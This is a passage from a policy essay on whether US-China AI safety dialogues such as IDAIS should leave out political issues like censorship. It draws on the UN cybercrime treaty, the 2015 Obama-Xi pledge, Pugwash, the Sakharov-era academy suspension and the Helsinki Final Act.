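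Russia's 2021 draft of a UN cybercrime treaty included extremism, incitement to "subversive" activity and the use of digital information to mislead people. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* lists eleven kinds of crime from that draft that negotiators left out of the final text. The General Assembly adopted the treaty on 24 December 2024. It defines eleven offences, including illegal access to computers, online fraud and the sexual abuse of children.

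The old argument about terminology continued until the end of the negotiations on the UN cybercrime convention. Russia objected to the word "cybercrime" because it wanted the convention to cover any crime committed using information and communications technologies. The negotiators put "cybercrime" in the title and added a long subtitle about other crimes and electronic evidence. Russia went along with the text but dissociated itself from the title, according to CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*.

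The convention kept its human rights protections as well. Iran proposed deleting a paragraph stating that nothing in the convention permits suppressing freedoms such as expression and religion, along with an article on safeguards. More than 100 countries voted against each deletion. The convention also lets a country refuse a request for help if it has good reason to believe the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions.

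But the convention can still apply to political speech. It lets governments cooperate in collecting electronic evidence of the eleven listed offences and of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Each country sets its own sentences. The Atlantic Council's *The UN finally advances a convention on cybercrime* gives the example of someone in Russia who displays a rainbow flag, which the authorities can treat as an extremist symbol. A repeat offence carries up to four years, so it counts as a serious crime. Human Rights Watch's *New UN Cybercrime Treaty Primed for Abuse* (2024) urged governments not to ratify the convention, partly because it requires them to create broad powers of electronic surveillance.

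A Norwegian prosecutor could refuse the Russian request, since displaying the flag is not a crime in Norway. Meduza explains that the clause applies when both countries treat the act as serious. The clause is therefore most useful to governments that punish the same kinds of speech, and people who flee from one such country to another are most at risk.

The negotiators also agreed to begin talks in Vienna in January 2027 on a protocol that could add crimes to the convention. Russia and Egypt have already submitted proposals, but 60 countries have to join the convention before its members can consider a protocol for adoption. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and ten months after the signing ceremony in Hanoi, only Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam had ratified it.

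Pavlova and colleagues think it highly likely that Russia and others will propose provisions on AI during these talks, partly to gauge support for treaties on AI "safety". If so, the dispute over information security would extend to AI through a criminal law treaty, even if the scientists leave it out of their statements.

The cybercrime convention suggests that a list of specific acts keeps political content out better than a general category does. Negotiators removed extremism from the list of offences, but a government can still have it treated as a "serious crime" by lengthening the prison sentence for it. By the same reasoning, "AI incidents", the general term in the official Chinese text of September 2026, may leave more room for political content than the Beijing red lines, which list specific acts.

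The comparison with AI is limited because Russia could use a UN vote to start negotiations that the West opposed. A dialogue between the United States and China needs both governments' agreement, and scientists choose whether to sign IDAIS statements. Political content is therefore more likely to enter these talks through how officials later interpret a vague term than through a formal proposal.

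### The 2015 pledge and the word "intent"

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi each promised that his government would not conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". This wording left out spying for national security, which neither government was willing to give up.

Suppose Chinese hackers steal the design of an engine from an American company that supplies both airlines and the air force. American officials would call it commercial theft if a Chinese manufacturer later used the design in an airliner. Chinese officials could deny involvement or regard the engine as a legitimate military target. The stolen files would be the same in either case, so whether the theft broke the pledge would depend only on its purpose.

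Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, calls the agreement "short-lived and unenforceable" because neither government trusts the other to judge intent. Kimmel says an AI agreement based on terms such as "controllable" likewise "carries little weight" if the two countries define them differently. Kimmel still wants censorship left out of the official talks, arguing that the two governments will never agree about it.

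Kimmel also asked 13 people to rate twelve possible topics for those talks. The seven former American officials, who had negotiated with China for the government, thought only nuclear risk and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software had a better than even chance of leading to progress. The six people who worked on unofficial AI dialogues with Chinese scientists were more optimistic about nearly every topic. Kimmel found most of the 13 through professional contacts, so the ratings are weak evidence on their own, but the former officials' lower expectations are still a useful warning.

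An AI agreement can apply regardless of intent, as the red line on self-replication does. A promise not to "misuse" AI would be much closer to the 2015 pledge, which depended on intent.

### Pugwash

Supporters of IDAIS usually prefer to compare it to the Pugwash conferences. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to discuss nuclear weapons "not as members of this or that nation, continent or creed". Two years later, about thirty people met in Pugwash, the Canadian village that gave the conferences their name. The participants did not try to settle whether communism or capitalism was better.

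Gardels, whose institute hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice, presents Pugwash as its model. He credits the Pugwash conferences, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, with influencing several agreements, including the partial ban on nuclear tests, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The scientists may well have helped, but governments had strong reasons of their own to limit nuclear weapons, especially after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. This makes it hard to tell how much influence the scientists had, just as it is hard to tell how much IDAIS contributed to China's AI safety association.

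Guest and colleagues make the more limited point that the Pugwash meetings went ahead even though the Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans did. That is a sound precedent for inviting Chinese scientists who advise the state.

Pugwash is a weaker precedent for leaving out political content. Nuclear warheads are not a means of censorship, so scientists could discuss limiting them without discussing what Soviet citizens were allowed to read. The safeguards that the London signatories recommended also serve content security, so those scientists are closer to the political dispute than the physicists at Pugwash were.

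### The Sakharov suspension

The US National Academy of Sciences faced a more direct conflict between cooperation and human rights. It had run an exchange programme with the Soviet academy since 1959. In January 1980 the Soviet government exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov to the city of Gorky. Sakharov was a critic of the government's policies and a foreign associate of the American academy. Philip Handler, the American academy's president, called the exile "an act of deliberate bad will", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US scientist says exile will hurt US-Soviet flow*.

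The academy cut off only some contact. In February its council suspended joint symposia, workshops and new projects for six months, and later extended the suspension until 1985. It let individual scientists decide about visits according to their own consciences. It also exempted a new initiative on arms control, which it considered too important to stop, according to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), the American academies' own history of the relationship.

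Specialists from the two academies held an exploratory meeting in June 1981 and began regular closed talks in January 1982. They had met 30 times by 2004. Roald Sagdeev, a Soviet physicist, recalled in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Velikhov became an important alternative channel while the two governments were not seriously discussing nuclear weapons.

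The American academy thus protested about human rights to the same institution with which it was discussing arms control. The IDAIS scientists have held talks but have made no joint protest.

### Do narrow talks make repressive institutions respectable?

Critics at the time thought such talks suited the Soviet government. *Eight Steps for Fairer U.S.-Soviet People-to-People Exchanges*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued that Moscow wanted Americans to consider arms control in isolation so that nobody would discuss the Soviet political system alongside it. On this view, silence about repression is a concession because it lets the repressive state appear to be a normal partner and control the conversation with its guests.

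Soviet records support part of that argument. *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (Bukovsky Archive, 2016), a translation of a secret Communist Party file, shows that the party's leaders approved the arms control talks in December 1980 and ordered the Soviet academy to submit its delegates' names and instructions for confirmation. The party therefore decided what the Soviet scientists could say to the Americans.

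The same objection applies to IDAIS. Some of its signatories come from institutions that helped draft China's chatbot standard. A Chinese institution could use that association to claim that leading Western scientists support all its work on *anquan*, including content control.

One reply is that party control made the talks less free but also more useful. According to the file, copies of the decision went to the Soviet foreign and defence ministers. A delegation that speaks for its government can also carry a warning back to it. This is a large part of the case for inviting Chinese scientists who hold official posts.

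Defenders of contact can also point to the American academy's withdrawal. By 1985 its council had concluded that its channels to the Soviet academy had become too weak to offer any realistic hope of getting help for persecuted scientists. The American academy resumed broad cooperation while Sakharov was still in exile. At a joint press conference in Moscow in 1988, the Soviet academy's president admitted that his country's human rights record was unsatisfactory. The National Research Council calls this admission probably the most significant direct effect of the American academy's stand.

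That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the academy was judging its own decisions and because Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, was relaxing controls throughout Soviet society by 1988. Two decades of friendly exchange had not protected Sakharov, and the suspension that followed did not free him.

The argument that contact helps people silenced by the state is strongest when visiting scientists use their access to speak up for them. In 1977 a review panel praised the US–Soviet exchange programme partly because it let American scientists raise human rights abuses with Soviet colleagues. In 1980 delegates to an international scientific forum sent the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, a telegram asking for Sakharov's return. The IDAIS scientists may raise such matters in private. If they never do, their defenders can still argue that the talks reduce the risk of catastrophe,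 but not that they help people the state silences.

### Helsinki put security and human rights together

Negotiators in the 1970s took the opposite approach and put political disputes on the agenda. The Soviet Union wanted a conference to confirm Europe's post-war borders and the principle that states should not interfere in each other's affairs. Brezhnev told the French president that if anyone used wider contacts to shake the Soviet system, "our answer will be a strong 'no'". The historians Badalassi and Snyder write in *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War* that the West Europeans accepted the conference on condition that it also covered human rights, contacts between people, and the flow of information.

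Thirty-five countries signed the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975). Its ten principles include the inviolability of borders, non-intervention and respect for human rights. The signatories agreed to apply all ten "equally and unreservedly" and to interpret each in the light of the others, so a government could not formally accept the principle on borders while ignoring the one on human rights. Including human rights did not prevent the signatories from also agreeing on measures to reduce the danger of misunderstandings leading to armed conflict.

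The provisions on rights had effects that few people expected. Soviet newspapers published the text, and in 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov set up a group in Moscow to monitor whether the government was keeping its promises. Similar groups formed elsewhere, including Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia. The authorities arrested Orlov and many others and sent some activists into exile. But the signatories had also agreed to hold follow-up meetings, and Western diplomats used these to keep asking about the promises. Many historians, though not all, think this process helped to end the Cold War. The American civil rights organisation NAACP also cited the Helsinki principles against its own government.

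The Helsinki Final Act is the strongest precedent for a wider AI agenda because it shows that rivals can make progress on security without leaving out human rights. A similar AI agreement might combine limits on dangerous systems with promises about surveillance and access to information, and include regular meetings to review both.

The Helsinki bargain would be difficult to repeat. The West could offer recognition of Europe's postwar borders, which the Soviet Union badly wanted. China might want access to advanced chips, but the scientists at IDAIS can't offer it, and American officials have been tightening export controls. Chinese participants could also be punished, as Orlov was.

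A wide agenda would also include the other government's demands. The Final Act affirmed each state's right to choose its political system and determine its own laws, as the Soviet Union wanted. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for similar language about AI, and perhaps for a duty to combat "false or distorted news" like the one in the 2018 UN resolution. A broad agreement could then give China's content rules more international recognition than the scientists' silence has given them.

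Helsinki was also slow. The negotiations took almost three years, and the monitoring groups and review meetings took more than a decade to have their full effect. But the scientists in London expected small groups of attackers to acquire some of a state's hacking abilities within a year.
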